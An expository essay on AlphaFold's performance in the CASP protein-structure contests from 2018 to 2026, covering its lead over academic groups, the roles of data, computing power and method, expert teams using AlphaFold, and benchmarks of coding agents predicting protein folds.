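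AlphaFold's other defeat was on a 116-residue domain from a ring at the base of a bacterium's flagellum, the whip-like tail it swims with. A second protein from the same ring contains the long, wrongly angled sheet described earlier. Part of each copy of that protein sits in its neighbour, and AlphaFold could not distinguish contacts within one chain from contacts between two. Its score rose from 50.5 to 59.7 when the assessors compared its model with a version of the structure in which that part stays with its own chain.

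The remaining failure was a 76-residue domain from the tail of a virus. Three copies of the protein wind around each other, and about 45 of the domain's residues take on their shape only when the other copies are present. AlphaFold placed about 20 of those residues correctly relative to each other, while the other groups missed all of them.

These failures show AlphaFold's limits, but they hardly reduce its lead. It had the best model for three of the five, and where it lost, the winners had mostly not solved the problem either.

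### The assessors' verdict

AlphaFold's results were good enough to make the assessors suspicious. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* describes a meeting in August 2020, when they knew AlphaFold only as group 427. Grishin remarked that the group either was close to solving the folding problem or had somehow cheated. In response, Andrei Lupas's laboratory entered a membrane protein whose structure nobody had solved, so DeepMind could not have obtained the answer in advance. AlphaFold's model scored about 80 and the next best about 55. The laboratory already had X-ray data for the protein, and it used AlphaFold's model to work out the structure.

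The 2020 targets were the hardest yet, according to the organisers' comparison of them with known structures, so easy targets do not explain the scores either. In any case, easier targets would have raised the other groups' scores too.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that the problem of computing a protein's structure from its sequence was solved, "at least for single, ordered, proteins". AlQuraishi agreed and thought most people at the conference did too. Some scientists objected that AlphaFold does not show how a protein folds, but CASP does not test that.

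Others objected that a real protein folds without information about its relatives, whereas AlphaFold relies on an alignment of related sequences. The organisers replied that the accuracy of the best models for the 2020 FM targets did not fall as alignments got smaller, and that the method could work even with a single sequence. Later evidence supports the objection. Huang and colleagues cite a test on 29 FM targets in which AlphaFold 2's average TM-score was 0.79 with alignments but 0.38 with only the target's own sequence. AlphaFold usually needs at least a few related sequences, so the organisers' verdict is reasonable for most natural proteins, though not for every possible sequence.

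### Comparison with 2018

The table compares AlphaFold's results in the two rounds. "Hard" means FM and borderline domains. Where there are two figures, the second is the runner-up's.

| Measure | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Summed z-score, all classes, floor at −2 | 120.4 and 107.6 | 244.0 and 90.8 |
| Average z-score per domain, all classes | 1.16 and 1.03 | 2.65 and 0.99 |
| Average z-score per domain, hard | 1.59 and 1.12 | 2.51 and 1.02 |
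| AlphaFold's average GDT_TS, hard | 61.4 | 84.6 |
| Hard domains on which AlphaFold reached a GDT_TS of 70 | 11 of 43 | 33 of 38 |
| Targets on which AlphaFold had the best model | about a third | 88 of 97 |

The z-scores for hard domains in 2018 and 2020 are not quite comparable. The 2018 scores use each group's best model, while the 2020 scores use the model each group ranked first and include a small term for physical plausibility. These changes could not account for much of the growth in AlphaFold's lead, because the runner-up was about one standard deviation above the field in both years, while AlphaFold went from slightly ahead of the runner-up to far ahead.

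The most informative single figure for AlphaFold's lead in 2020 is its 18-point advantage in GDT_TS on hard targets over the other groups' best results combined. This is a demanding comparison, and weak entries do not affect it. However, it covers only hard targets, and a biologist whose protein has a close template would have gained much less from switching to AlphaFold.

### The lead in years

AlphaFold 1's lead lasted two years at most. Pereira and colleagues found that the second-best method of 2020, Baker's updated trRosetta, was more accurate than AlphaFold had been in 2018. Even the automated servers of 2020 performed about as well as the best groups of 2018.

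AlphaFold 2 was some six years ahead of the runner-up, judged by what AlQuraishi had forecast after the 2018 round. He had expected the typical backbone error to fall to about 4 Å by 2022, and the runner-up was already roughly there in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS was above 90 that year, which he had not expected until the late 2020s, or about 2028. This is one expert's forecast, and it was too cautious even for the runner-up.

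Scores on hard targets give another rough estimate of the lead, about eight years. The best first-choice models averaged 62 in 2018, including AlphaFold 1, and 66.5 in 2020, excluding AlphaFold 2. At 4.5 points per two-year round, the other groups would have needed four more rounds to close the 18.1-point gap. Eight years is probably too long, because the inclusion of AlphaFold 1 in the 2018 figure and the greater difficulty of the 2020 targets both make the others' progress look slower than it was. Progress in this field has also come in jumps, so a steady rate is a poor guide.

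Baker's laboratory came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy in 2021 with a new program, RoseTTAFold. By then its researchers had heard DeepMind outline its method at the CASP conference and knew that such accuracy was possible. The estimates of six to eight years are guesses at how long the other groups would have taken without that help.

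## What produced the lead: people, computing power, data or method

DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP as an expert group, so its team could correct the predictions by hand. The team did so for only a few targets, and these corrections explain little of the lead. DeepMind also had more computing power than its academic rivals and organised its research differently, though it used almost the same structures and sequences as they did. Other groups' later attempts to rebuild AlphaFold 2 help show which of these differences mattered.

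### Running the system

During the 2020 round, researchers took weekly turns running AlphaFold 2, one at a time. According to Jumper and colleagues' paper on the contest, the researcher on duty checked each prediction with a standard set of plots. One warning sign was a low pLDDT, the system's estimate of its own accuracy, across the whole chain. Another was a mismatch between the distances the network predicted and those in the finished structure, which could mean that the protein had a second shape. Each prediction took at most a day, which left plenty of time to try again before the deadline.

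When a prediction looked doubtful, the team tried to fix it and also to improve the software so that similar cases would not need a person. The team could install new versions during the contest, and a daily test of the whole system caught changes that made it less accurate.

Almost all predictions went to CASP without manual changes, but three targets got substantial help. The most laborious was the 2,180-residue viral protein that CASP released in pieces, an RNA polymerase. The team went through four steps:

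1. It predicted each of the nine pieces from that piece's own sequence. Four pieces had few known relatives, and AlphaFold 2 had little confidence in its models of them.
2. It predicted the whole chain at once. The search now found more relatives for those four pieces, but one piece came out less compact than before and another almost unfolded. The team suspected that the network, which had trained on stretches of 256 residues, could not cope with such a long chain.
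3. It cut the alignment for the whole chain into parts and predicted the pieces separately again. Each piece now had the extra relatives and a manageable length.
4. It gave several of these models back to the network as templates for the whole chain, then cut the submitted models out of the result.

During the contest the team had only pLDDT to guide it. The GDT_TS scores, calculated afterwards, show how much each step helped:

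| Piece | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 (submitted) | Improved system, no manual help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1033 | 44.0 | 85.7 | 89.0 | 87.7 | 87.0 |
| T1040 | 55.0 | 30.8 | 70.0 | 71.7 | 69.2 |
| T1043 | 16.6 | 53.2 | 76.2 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| Average of all nine | 67.4 | 76.7 | 81.6 | 85.4 | 86.5 |

The last column shows the automated system at the end of the contest. By then the team had trained the network further on stretches of 384 residues, and it could process the whole chain at once. On average, the automated system did slightly better than the manual procedure.

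The second target was LmrP (T1024), the transport protein with two shapes. The team added models made with selected templates, which raised the best full-chain GDT_TS among the five submitted models from 60.8 to 79.3. The team did not change AlphaFold's first choice.

For ORF8 (T1064), the coronavirus protein, the team used extra sequences, an experimental network and published biology. Earlier research suggested that the protein has nine beta strands, the stretches of chain that line up to form sheets. Models with a higher pLDDT also contained more beta strand, which made the team more confident in ranking them by pLDDT. Academic experts had long used this kind of outside knowledge to choose between models.

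Over all 92 domains, the interventions raised the average GDT_TS of the first-choice models by 1.14 points, or about 105 points in total, compared with the automated system as it stood when CASP released each target. The polymerase accounts for about 79 of those points if the comparison is with step 2. It can't be with step 1, because that would give 162 points, more than the total. ORF8 probably gained the other 26, so its unadjusted model would have scored about 61, still well above the best rival's 42.9.

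On the 38 hardest domains, AlphaFold led the best of the other groups' models by an average of 18.1 points. Even if all 105 points gained from the interventions came from those domains, they would account for only 2.8 points of that average lead.

The interventions added only 0.01 points to what the automated system could achieve by the end of the contest. This comparison slightly overstates how well the software worked without help, because the team had improved it after seeing where it failed on some of the same targets. But the most important change, training on longer stretches, should also help with long proteins other than the polymerase. The operators' most useful work was therefore finding faults that the designers could fix, and in this team the operators and designers were often the same people.

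### Data

All the structures that AlphaFold 2 trained on were public by 30 April 2018, the day before CASP released the first target of its 2018 round. Its rivals in 2020 could have used all of them, plus two more years of structures. DeepMind's own sequence database, BFD, was no great advantage, since other CASP teams used it too. *AlphaFold 2 is here*, a commentary from July 2021, describes the system's method of collecting sequences and templates as much like that of most other entrants.

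The main exception was AlphaFold 2's own predictions, which DeepMind used to train the final network. Other groups could not have made such good predictions, but only because they had no network like AlphaFold 2.

The shared data made the result possible, because AlphaFold 2 learned from decades of laboratory measurements and needs related sequences for most proteins. But the data cannot explain why one group did so much better than the rest, because every group had them.

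In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) tested how many protein structures AlphaFold 2's design needs for training. DeepMind had released AlphaFold 2 without its training code, so the team wrote its own version and trained it from scratch. OpenFold was almost as accurate as the original, with an average GDT_TS of 73.8 compared with 74.6 for AlphaFold 2 on 90 domains from the 2022 round of CASP, according to *OpenProteinSet*, which describes the training data.

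The full training of OpenFold included structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, so it was not completely independent. For the tests with less data, Ahdritz and colleagues left those structures out. They trained the network briefly on smaller sets and measured its lDDT, calculated from alpha carbons only, on nearly 200 other proteins:

| Training structures | lDDT |
|---|---|
| Full set, about 132,000 chains | 83 |
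| 10,000 chains picked at random | 81 |
| 1,000 chains picked at random | 64 |
| About 2,000 chains, from 5% of known topologies | 57 |
| 15,400 chains made mostly of helices | 69 |
| 21,100 chains made mostly of sheets | 71 |

OpenFold scored about 90 when fully trained, and only about two points lower when the team removed more than 90% of the training structures. Leaving out whole kinds of fold reduced accuracy more than leaving out chains at random, but a network trained mostly on helices still gave the sheets in one test protein roughly the right shape.

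Ahdritz and colleagues note that the version trained on 1,000 chains did better than AlphaFold 1, whose median lDDT in 2018 was 62. They conclude that the new design needs about a hundred times less data. That figure is probably too high, because AlphaFold 1 trained on 29,427 domains by DeepMind's own count, which makes the ratio closer to 30. The two scores also come from different proteins. According to *John Jumper* (2025), a summary of a talk, Jumper also considers the research behind AlphaFold 2 worth a hundredfold increase in data, but he may have taken the number from the OpenFold team.

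These tests reduced only the number of structures, and the network still received full alignments of related sequences. The tests therefore show that AlphaFold 2's design could work with far fewer measured structures than DeepMind had, but not that it would work on a problem without such alignments.

### Computing power

DeepMind trained the network for about 11 days on 128 cores of its parent company's AI chips (TPUs), according to Jumper and colleagues' main paper on the method. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi called this "a lot of compute by academic standards" but thought it unsurprising for such a problem. The OpenFold team trained its network on 44 graphics processors (GPUs) for about 50,000 GPU-hours, or about 47 days if all of them ran continuously.

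OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy after 1,500 GPU-hours, or about eight days on eight GPUs. A well-equipped academic laboratory could therefore have trained a good version of AlphaFold 2 in 2020 if it had known the design.

Finding the design probably took much more computing power than the final training, because a team has to train many networks that turn out to be worse. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi argued that although AlphaFold 1's final form was simple, DeepMind had tried and discarded more complicated versions first, and was unlikely to have found the simple one without the staff and computers to test ideas quickly. The published figures for AlphaFold 2 cover only the final training, so they understate this advantage. TPUs also have a lot of memory, which matters because attention requires memory that grows with the square of the input's length.

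DeepMind also used a great deal of computing power to make predictions. AlQuraishi reports that Demis Hassabis, the company's head, said each protein took 5 to 40 GPUs for hours to days. AlQuraishi found this "insane" and could not explain it.

At CASP, AlphaFold 2 ran the main part of its network several times on different samples of the alignment and combined the results. After the contest, Jumper and colleagues found that a single run was about as accurate and eight times faster. For a protein of 384 residues, the time on one GPU fell from 9.2 minutes to 1.1. The extra computing at prediction time therefore explains little of the lead.

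Computing power was also not enough without a suitable method. In a talk transcribed in InfoCaptor's *Nobel Laureate John Jumper*, Jumper recalls working at a company that had built its own chips to simulate how proteins move. He lost access to that hardware when he left for graduate school, so he looked for ways to learn from data "instead of very large compute". Atom-by-atom simulation could still fold only small proteins when AlphaFold 2 came out.

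### DeepMind and the academic field

DeepMind won with fewer people than the academic field had as a whole. AlQuraishi estimated in 2018 that its team had about ten researchers, most of them specialists in machine learning, while dozens of academic groups had perhaps a few hundred between them. The AlphaFold 2 team was larger, and its paper on the contest has 33 authors, but it was still small compared with the field.

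AlQuraishi called the 2018 result "a serious indictment of academic science" and blamed it partly on secrecy. Groups tended to guard their discoveries until CASP announced its results, so they learned from each other only once every two years. Machine learning researchers typically share new work within months, and DeepMind's researchers could presumably share what they learned with each other all the time. AlQuraishi thought that Jinbo Xu's and Yang Zhang's groups together knew enough to build a system that might have rivalled AlphaFold 1.

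This explanation fits 2018 better than 2020. DeepMind's talks at the 2018 conference were detailed enough for many groups to reproduce its results, and Baker's laboratory published trRosetta between the two rounds. The academic groups so shared a good starting point, yet they finished much further behind AlphaFold 2 than they had behind AlphaFold 1. More openness would have helped them use each other's ideas, but nobody outside DeepMind seems to have had all the ideas behind AlphaFold 2. Faster sharing might have produced them over a longer period.

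AlQuraishi also pointed to differences in how academic laboratories and DeepMind worked. The laboratories had almost no well-paid research engineers, although scaling up the training of a network is largely a software problem. They relied on students and postdocs, who leave after a few years and need to make names for themselves. DeepMind's researchers had little administrative work, stayed in the same job for years and shared the credit. The team's abstract for the 2020 conference had 18 joint first authors.

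He thought the particular people on the team mattered more than any of these factors, and suspected that a different group within DeepMind would have got a different result. That is plausible but nearly impossible to check, since DeepMind ran the project only once.

Money was not enough by itself. Drug companies had plenty of it and a much stronger commercial interest in proteins than Google. Some had private collections of structures that rivalled the public archive for certain protein families. But by AlQuraishi's account, drug companies spent almost nothing on new methods of structure prediction.

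The problem also suited DeepMind's approach, because CASP provided a clear goal and a public ranking. AlQuraishi thinks that a focused, well-coordinated team is good at answering a question like this one but less good at finding new questions. Although he would still rather have AlphaFold 2, he also sees a drawback in how quickly it was developed. If the work had taken ten years, several laboratories would probably have published different ideas along the way, some of them useful for other problems.

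### Ideas and engineering

AlQuraishi guessed in 2018 that about half of AlphaFold 1's improvement came from a few simple ideas, such as using the whole distribution of each predicted distance, and the other half from the engineering of the neural network. If that was right, he wrote, academic groups should soon be able to improve substantially. By 2020 they had overtaken AlphaFold 1. However, one of the simple ideas he counted, the reference state, later turned out to matter little.

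He gave ideas more of the credit for AlphaFold 2. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, he wrote that the system contained enough ideas for six or seven solid machine-learning papers, with many innovations that "have nothing to do with compute power".

RoseTTAFold, the program that Baker's laboratory built in response, is the best available test of this view. The laboratory had the same public data before and after the 2020 conference, so what it mainly gained there was an outline of how AlphaFold 2 worked. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five features that DeepMind had described, including attention, direct use of the aligned sequences and end-to-end training. DeepMind had not yet published the details, so the laboratory tried many ways of combining these features.

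The first successful version of RoseTTAFold passed information back and forth between the alignment and a map of distances, and was considerably more accurate than trRosetta. Adding a third track for the positions of the atoms in space improved it again. On the 2020 CASP targets, RoseTTAFold did better than the best entries from every group except DeepMind. The structures of those targets were public by then, so this was not a blind test.

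RoseTTAFold also did well in a blind test. From 15 May 2021, less than six months after the conference, the laboratory ran it in CAMEO, which continuously tests servers on newly measured structures. In the first five weeks it beat all the other servers on 69 medium and hard targets. After a search of about an hour and a half, it needed about ten minutes on a single GPU for a protein of up to 400 residues.

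The same laboratory therefore made up much of its deficit within months, without DeepMind's data or computers. This is strong evidence that it had mainly lacked the method in 2020. Knowing that such accuracy was possible must also have helped.

RoseTTAFold was still less accurate than AlphaFold 2. Baek and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: limited computer memory, which restricted the size of their networks; differences in design; and DeepMind's use of more computing power for each prediction. The third is probably the weakest, because AlphaFold 2 lost little accuracy when it made fewer runs. Memory may have mattered more. However, the length of the protein stretches used in training is unlikely to be the main problem, because Baek and colleagues trained on stretches totalling 260 residues, about the same as the 256 that DeepMind used for most of its training.

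Academic researchers had been more than a few months behind DeepMind. AlQuraishi argues that their pace is better measured by the progress from Rosetta in 2018 to trRosetta in 2020 than by the jump from trRosetta to RoseTTAFold, which depended on DeepMind's ideas. Even the earlier progress owed a lot to AlphaFold 1. Soon after the 2020 results, he thought academic groups would have needed ten years to match AlphaFold 2, while a friend thought two. After reading the method paper, he settled on at least five or six.

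DeepMind's researchers contributed far more by designing AlphaFold 2 than by running it. In the Nobel lecture *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction* (2024), Jumper recalled that after AlphaFold 1 the team spent time trying to predict structures without evolutionary information, to learn how to build physics into the network. The finished system still used alignments, but the team had also built its knowledge of geometry into the design, for example in the triangle updates. According to VoiceRank's summary of an interview with Jumper, one much-discussed idea, the special treatment of rotations in space, accounted for about 2.5 of 30 GDT points. Once DeepMind had described the design, Baker's laboratory and the OpenFold team could use it without its inventors.

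## Expert teams using AlphaFold against AlphaFold alone, 2022 to 2026

DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code in July 2021, so expert groups could use it in the next round of CASP, in 2022. CASP's rankings for that round also included AlphaFold 2 run with its standard settings. The gap between those runs and the best groups shows roughly how much specialists can improve on the software alone. For single proteins, the gap was small from the start and came mostly from a few hard targets. Specialists could add more for complexes, in which two or more proteins bind to each other, especially when one of the proteins was an antibody.

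### Single proteins in 2022

*Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* ranks 118 groups on 109 domains. Four of the entries were controls. Two ran DeepMind's version of AlphaFold 2, and two ran ColabFold, a popular version with a faster search for related sequences.

No group stood out as AlphaFold 2 had in 2020. An expert group, PEZYFoldings, came first, followed by two automated servers, UM-TBM and Yang-Server. All three used AlphaFold 2. The best method that didn't use it was the Baker laboratory's RoseTTAFold2, in 28th place.

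| Entry | Type | Median GDT_TS | Right topology | GDT_TS of 90 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZYFoldings | expert | 89.7 | 101 of 107 | 53 |
| Yang | expert | 89.3 | 105 of 108 | 51 |
| UM-TBM | server | 87.4 | 105 of 109 | 46 |
| ColabFold | standard AlphaFold 2 | 86.7 | 93 of 109 | 42 |
| NBIS-af2-standard | standard AlphaFold 2 | 85.9 | 93 of 109 | 38 |

These figures are for first-choice models, and the assessors counted a model's topology as correct if its GDT_TS was at least 45. The winner's median was 3.0 points above ColabFold's and 3.8 above that of DeepMind's version, differences that a biologist with an ordinary protein would hardly have noticed.

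The best groups did much better on the proteins that AlphaFold 2 got wrong. UM-TBM's median was less than a point above ColabFold's, but it got the topology wrong on only four domains, while the standard runs got it wrong on 16. Most groups scored below 50 on 18 of the 109 domains, and the top-ranked groups were the ones that did well on those. Seventeen of the 18 were free-modelling targets, and seven came from viruses, whose proteins evolve so fast that their relatives are hard to recognise.

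The winner's median in 2022 was lower than AlphaFold 2's 92.4 in 2020, but the two rounds had different targets, with 39 free-modelling domains in 2022 and 23 in 2020. The lower median therefore doesn't show that experts made the software worse.

Crystallographers often use a predicted model to work out a structure from X-ray data, and no expert team beat colabfold_human, one of the controls, when the assessors tested models for this purpose. The assessors had X-ray data for 17 targets. They removed the low-confidence parts of each group's first-choice model, laid the rest over the measured structure and calculated how well it explained the data. AlphaFold 2's confidence scores probably helped, since they were among the most accurate in the contest and determined which parts the assessors removed.

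Automation had also taken over some work that people did in 2020, when DeepMind's team needed four manual steps to model a viral protein of 2,180 residues. In 2022, Yang-Server automatically modelled the longest target, a mosquito saliva protein of 2,735 residues. Its model scored 58 for the whole chain. Apart from the last 200 residues, the parts had the right shapes and fitted together accurately.

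Other targets were probably too hard for any operator. One protein from a cranefly virus forms unusually dense crystals, in which each copy touches at least 16 others. Its first 30 residues pack against four neighbouring copies rather than against their own chain. The protein also had no known relatives in the main public databases, and the best first-choice model of it scored 39.

### Single proteins in 2024

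By the 2024 round, CASP16, there was little left to gain on single proteins. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that the fold of every target was within the field's reach. The remaining errors involved irregular stretches, proteins cut short for the experiment and shapes that depend on contact with another chain. The top three entries all came from one laboratory, Yang's. CASP's *groups analysis* gives these results for the top four on 84 domains:

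| Place | Entry | Type | Average GDT_TS | Domains above 80 | Domains with the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yang-Server | server | 87.61 | 69 | 6 |
| 2 | Yang | expert | 87.56 | 70 | 7 |
| 3 | Yang-Multimer | server | 87.11 | 68 | 1 |
| 4 | Zheng-Server | server | 87.13 | 69 | 0 |

The first two rows come close to a controlled test of human input, because the same laboratory designed the server and submitted the expert entry. For the expert entry, the researchers could use their own judgement and had weeks for each target, compared with three days for the server. The expert entry's average was 0.05 points lower than the server's, so the researchers gained nothing measurable on single proteins by working on individual targets.

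Zheng-Server came fourth without having the best model for any domain. Most groups ran much the same software and got similar results, so avoiding mistakes was enough to place that high. The winner's average z-score was 0.43, compared with 2.65 for AlphaFold 2 in 2020.

More groups beat ColabFold than in 2022, but the assessors call the overall progress "very subtle". They attribute the improvement to growing skill with AlphaFold 2 and to the arrival of AlphaFold 3.

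### AlphaFold 3 in the 2024 round

DeepMind opened AlphaFold 3 to outside users in May 2024, just as the round began. AlphaFold 3 replaces the structure module with a *diffusion* process, which starts from random atom positions and removes the randomness step by step. Each random start can therefore give a different model of the same protein.

The assessors found AlphaFold 3 better than AlphaFold 2 on single proteins, particularly at estimating its own accuracy and picking the best of its predicted structures. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) call the improvement slight in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*. They judge AlphaFold 3 to be at or close to the state of the art in every area of the contest, and see barely any room to improve the predicted backbones of single proteins.

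DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's source code only after the 2024 round. During the round, entrants could use AlphaFold 3 through a website but could not modify it, whereas they had been modifying AlphaFold 2 for three years. The 2024 results may therefore understate what experts can add to AlphaFold 3.

### Complexes and antibodies

To predict the structure of a protein complex, software has to work out how each protein folds and where the proteins touch. In 2021, DeepMind released AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for this purpose. It can use correlated mutations between two proteins in the same way as those within one. To find the correlations between two proteins, the software has to match each species' version of one protein with the same species' version of the other.

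This does not work for antibodies. An animal's immune system develops an antibody against a particular target, its antigen, within weeks. The two proteins have not evolved together, so the alignment contains no record of where they touch.

CASP reports that predictions of protein complexes became much more accurate in 2022, and credits this mainly to AlphaFold 2 and methods built around it. Predicting complexes was still far from solved two years later. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, more than 30% of the targets were very difficult, and each group got only about a quarter of those right. Many of these difficult targets paired an antibody with its antigen.

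Most groups relied on AlphaFold-Multimer or AlphaFold 3, and the best groups did significantly better than either program with standard settings. This is compatible with Abriata and Dal Peraro's view that AlphaFold 3 is at or near the state of the art, because it can be close to the best available method and still do clearly worse on hard complexes. They also write that AlphaFold-based methods do best on complexes when experts guide them or when servers from the Yang, Zheng/Zhang and Cheng laboratories extend them.

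The ranking of the top groups depended on which models the assessors counted. MULTICOM's entries and Kiharalab led on the best of each group's submitted models. Their lead was smaller on the models that groups had ranked first, with Yang-Multimer and kozakovvajda close behind. Yang-Multimer was an automated server, so a group could be among the leaders without human help on individual targets, even on complexes.

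On antibody–antigen targets, the kozakovvajda group was well ahead of everyone else, with a success rate of over 60%. It did not use AlphaFold-Multimer or AlphaFold 3 as its main method. This is the clearest case since 2020 of specialists doing something important that AlphaFold could not. However, the group succeeded by using a different kind of software, so its result is little evidence about the value of human judgement.

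Since 2001, a separate contest called CAPRI (Critical Assessment of Predicted Interactions) has run blind tests of predictions of how proteins bind to form complexes. *Biomolecular Interaction Prediction in the Pre‐ and Post‐AlphaFold Era* (Lensink, Raouraoua and colleagues, 2025) concludes that "human predictors still outperform AI on difficult targets", particularly those with antibodies or nucleic acids.

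That wording could mislead, because by the later rounds most groups had built AI programs into their own methods. Much as at CASP, the comparison is therefore between experts using AI and AI alone. CAPRI's rounds stay open for three to six weeks, but servers must submit predictions within three days. The sample was also small, with only six targets from after AlphaFold 2's release, three of which involved antibodies.

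One target in these rounds was an enzyme that changes shape considerably when it binds DNA. AlphaFold predicted the shape of the DNA-bound chain, which had seemed almost impossible with earlier methods.

### What the best groups did

Many of the top groups in 2022 put most of their effort into the sequence alignments they gave AlphaFold 2. They collected related sequences from several databases, made several alignments of different sizes, ran AlphaFold 2 on each and chose among the results. The two servers in the top three did all of this automatically.

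People could still help by finding sequences that the usual search would miss. One target was an aphid protein of 159 residues with no relatives in the main databases. A handful of groups still modeled it well, apparently because they had found related sequences in the supplementary files of a published paper or in databases that other groups did not search. The assessors noted that such finds make it harder to compare methods, because a group can win by having better data.

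In 2024 CASP tried to separate the two effects. It invited each group to submit a sixth model, made only with alignments that the organisers supplied. Too few groups took part for anyone to conclude much from the test, and its design had flaws.

The best groups also changed the *construct*, the stretch of sequence they gave the program. AlphaFold may do better with part of a protein than with the whole chain, for example if a long floppy tail has nothing to do with the binding site. A server can try several fragments and keep the one that gives the most confident model, while a biologist who knows which part binds the protein's partner can choose the right fragment directly. Servers took three of the top four places on single proteins in 2024, so human choices of construct cannot have been decisive there. They may matter more for complexes, where there are more combinations to try.

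Another method was to run the program thousands of times with different random starts and settings. If each run has a chance p of giving a correct model, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one correct model in N runs is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

If one run in a thousand produces a correct model, five independent runs have a 0.5% chance of producing at least one, and 8,000 have a 99.97% chance. Real runs are not fully independent, because they share the same network and often the same alignment. If the network is systematically wrong about a protein, more runs may not help at all.

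Massive sampling takes computing power instead of human effort. In the second phase of the 2024 contest, the organisers gave every group about 8,000 models per target, made with a program called MassiveFold, so groups without large computers could compete at choosing among the models.

Sampling many models helps only if a group can recognise the best ones, which is the hard part. In the example above, about eight of the 8,000 models would be correct. A group that picked five at random would have only a 0.5% chance of including a correct one, no better than if it had made just five models.

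Most groups were poor at picking the best of their own five models. If a group ranked its models at random, its first choice would be the best one 20% of the time. About a third of the groups in 2022 did no better than that on single proteins. PEZYFoldings, the overall winner, was slightly below 20%, and so was ColabFold. As in 2020, though, AlphaFold 2's five models were often so alike that a wrong choice made little difference.

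Models of a complex can differ much more, since the partners may bind in different places. In 2024 PEZYFoldings was notably good at ranking its best model of a complex first, while MULTICOM and Kiharalab lost part of their lead because they ranked their models poorly. The assessors for single proteins and for complexes both called model selection a major weakness of the field. An expert who knows from a laboratory experiment which residues bind can rule out many wrong models. Without such knowledge, people mostly rely on the same confidence scores as the servers.

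For antibodies, the most promising approach was *docking*, which is much older than AlphaFold. Docking software starts with separate structures of the two proteins, which AlphaFold can often supply. It then tries a very large number of relative positions and scores each one by how well the surfaces fit and by its estimated energy. Docking doesn't need correlated mutations, so it matters less that the antibody and antigen lack a shared evolutionary history. The search and scoring are automatic, though CAPRI's experts have long combined them with what they know about a particular protein.

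Entrants also need to know a complex's *stoichiometry*, the number of copies of each protein in it. In 2024 CASP tested whether groups could work this out from the sequences. They did reasonably well, except on large assemblies and complexes unlike any known template. Groups built considerably better models when they knew the numbers in advance, which usually come from laboratory work.

Some groups combined AlphaFold 2 with older software. UM-TBM used AlphaFold 2's predictions to guide simulations in I-TASSER, partly to improve the side chains. In 2022 both UM-TBM and PEZYFoldings placed side chains slightly better than AlphaFold 2 had in 2020. PEZYFoldings also refined its finished models with a specially trained version of AlphaFold 2, but this helped only a little. Both groups added programs that could run without supervision.

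### The 2026 round

CASP saw signs of a plateau in the 2024 results and designed the 2026 round, CASP17, around problems AI still handled badly. It created a separate category for immune complexes, such as an antibody bound to its antigen. It also looked for other difficult cases, including membrane proteins, proteins with few known relatives and assemblies of more than 1,000 residues.

CASP first released each protein target without its stoichiometry (the number of copies of each chain), so groups had to work that out themselves to do well. It then released the complexes again with the stoichiometry, and the MassiveFold team supplied large sets of AlphaFold-based models after the servers' deadline. A group could win this second stage by choosing well among models that others had made.

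CASP planned to publish the results the day before its conference in Rome, which began on 30 November. A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report by Mao and Yang (2026) for China's Xinhua news agency. The team came first on single proteins in overall score and in the accuracy of the whole structure, and it was also the best at predicting stoichiometry. It led on immune complexes and on complexes in general, in the first stage and in the two stages combined.

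The team's software, EnsembleFold, adds evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs, then evaluates the candidate structures and selects from them. Yang-Server had done something similar in 2022 with two programs, AlphaFold 2 and trRosettaX2. The approach works best when the programs make different mistakes. Programs trained on the same public structures probably share some errors, so adding a fifth or sixth program may help less than adding a second.

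EnsembleFold ran on Tianhe, one of China's largest supercomputers, which would have allowed it to generate many candidate models. The team also came first in estimating the accuracy of other groups' models, on all three sets that CASP used, and that skill should be especially useful for choosing among many candidates. One of its first places was among servers, for complexes of proteins with nucleic acids, so at least part of the work was fully automatic.

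Xinhua got its information from the supercomputing centre, which was part of the winning team, and reported rankings without scores. First place on single proteins may mean little, since only half a point separated the first and fourth entries in 2024. First place on immune complexes is more impressive, because groups' results on antibodies had differed so much two years earlier. Neither ranking shows how far the team was ahead of AlphaFold 3 run with standard settings.

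### AI agents as operators

Much of the expert's remaining work is finding data, running programs and comparing the results. A *coding agent*, an AI model that writes and runs its own programs, could in principle do all of this. In December 2026, *Dream-Folding-Bench*, by Tong Zheng and colleagues, tested 12 agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on targets from the 2024 round of CASP.

Each agent had a fixed amount of time to predict the position of every atom. It could not use other neural networks, so AlphaFold was off limits. In the "open-book" version the agents could search databases of sequences and structures, and in the "closed-book" version they could not. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had these average scores:

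| Setting | Average GDT_TS |
|---|---|
| With databases | 56.9 |
| Without databases | 24.1 |

An average of 56.9 means that the agent often got the path of the chain roughly right. On targets with a close template, the agents approached AlphaFold 3's accuracy, but where a search found no template, they averaged less than half its score. Expert teams before AlphaFold also did much better on targets with a close template than on those without one.

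The closed-book score is no better than the 20 to 30 that CASP's organisers give for a random model. The agents evidently could not fold proteins from physical reasoning alone, at least in the time they had. *Dream-Folding-Bench* concludes that people have "totally underestimated" coding agents' ability to fold proteins. The open-book results partly support that claim, because a general-purpose agent put together a working prediction method without specialised networks, but the closed-book results do not.

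The agents also needed a way to tell which of their attempts was better. When Zheng and colleagues compared two attempts by the same agent, scores from Rosetta and from a traditional physics program identified the better one barely more often than chance. Foldit's players had the same trouble with Rosetta's energy function. AlphaFold's confidence score would probably have worked better, but the rules didn't allow it.

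Ouyang's *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* (2026) describes another benchmark, which put general AI models in the position of entrants in early CASP rounds. The models beat the best automated methods of the time, but Ouyang suspects that they were recalling biological data from their training instead of working out the fold.

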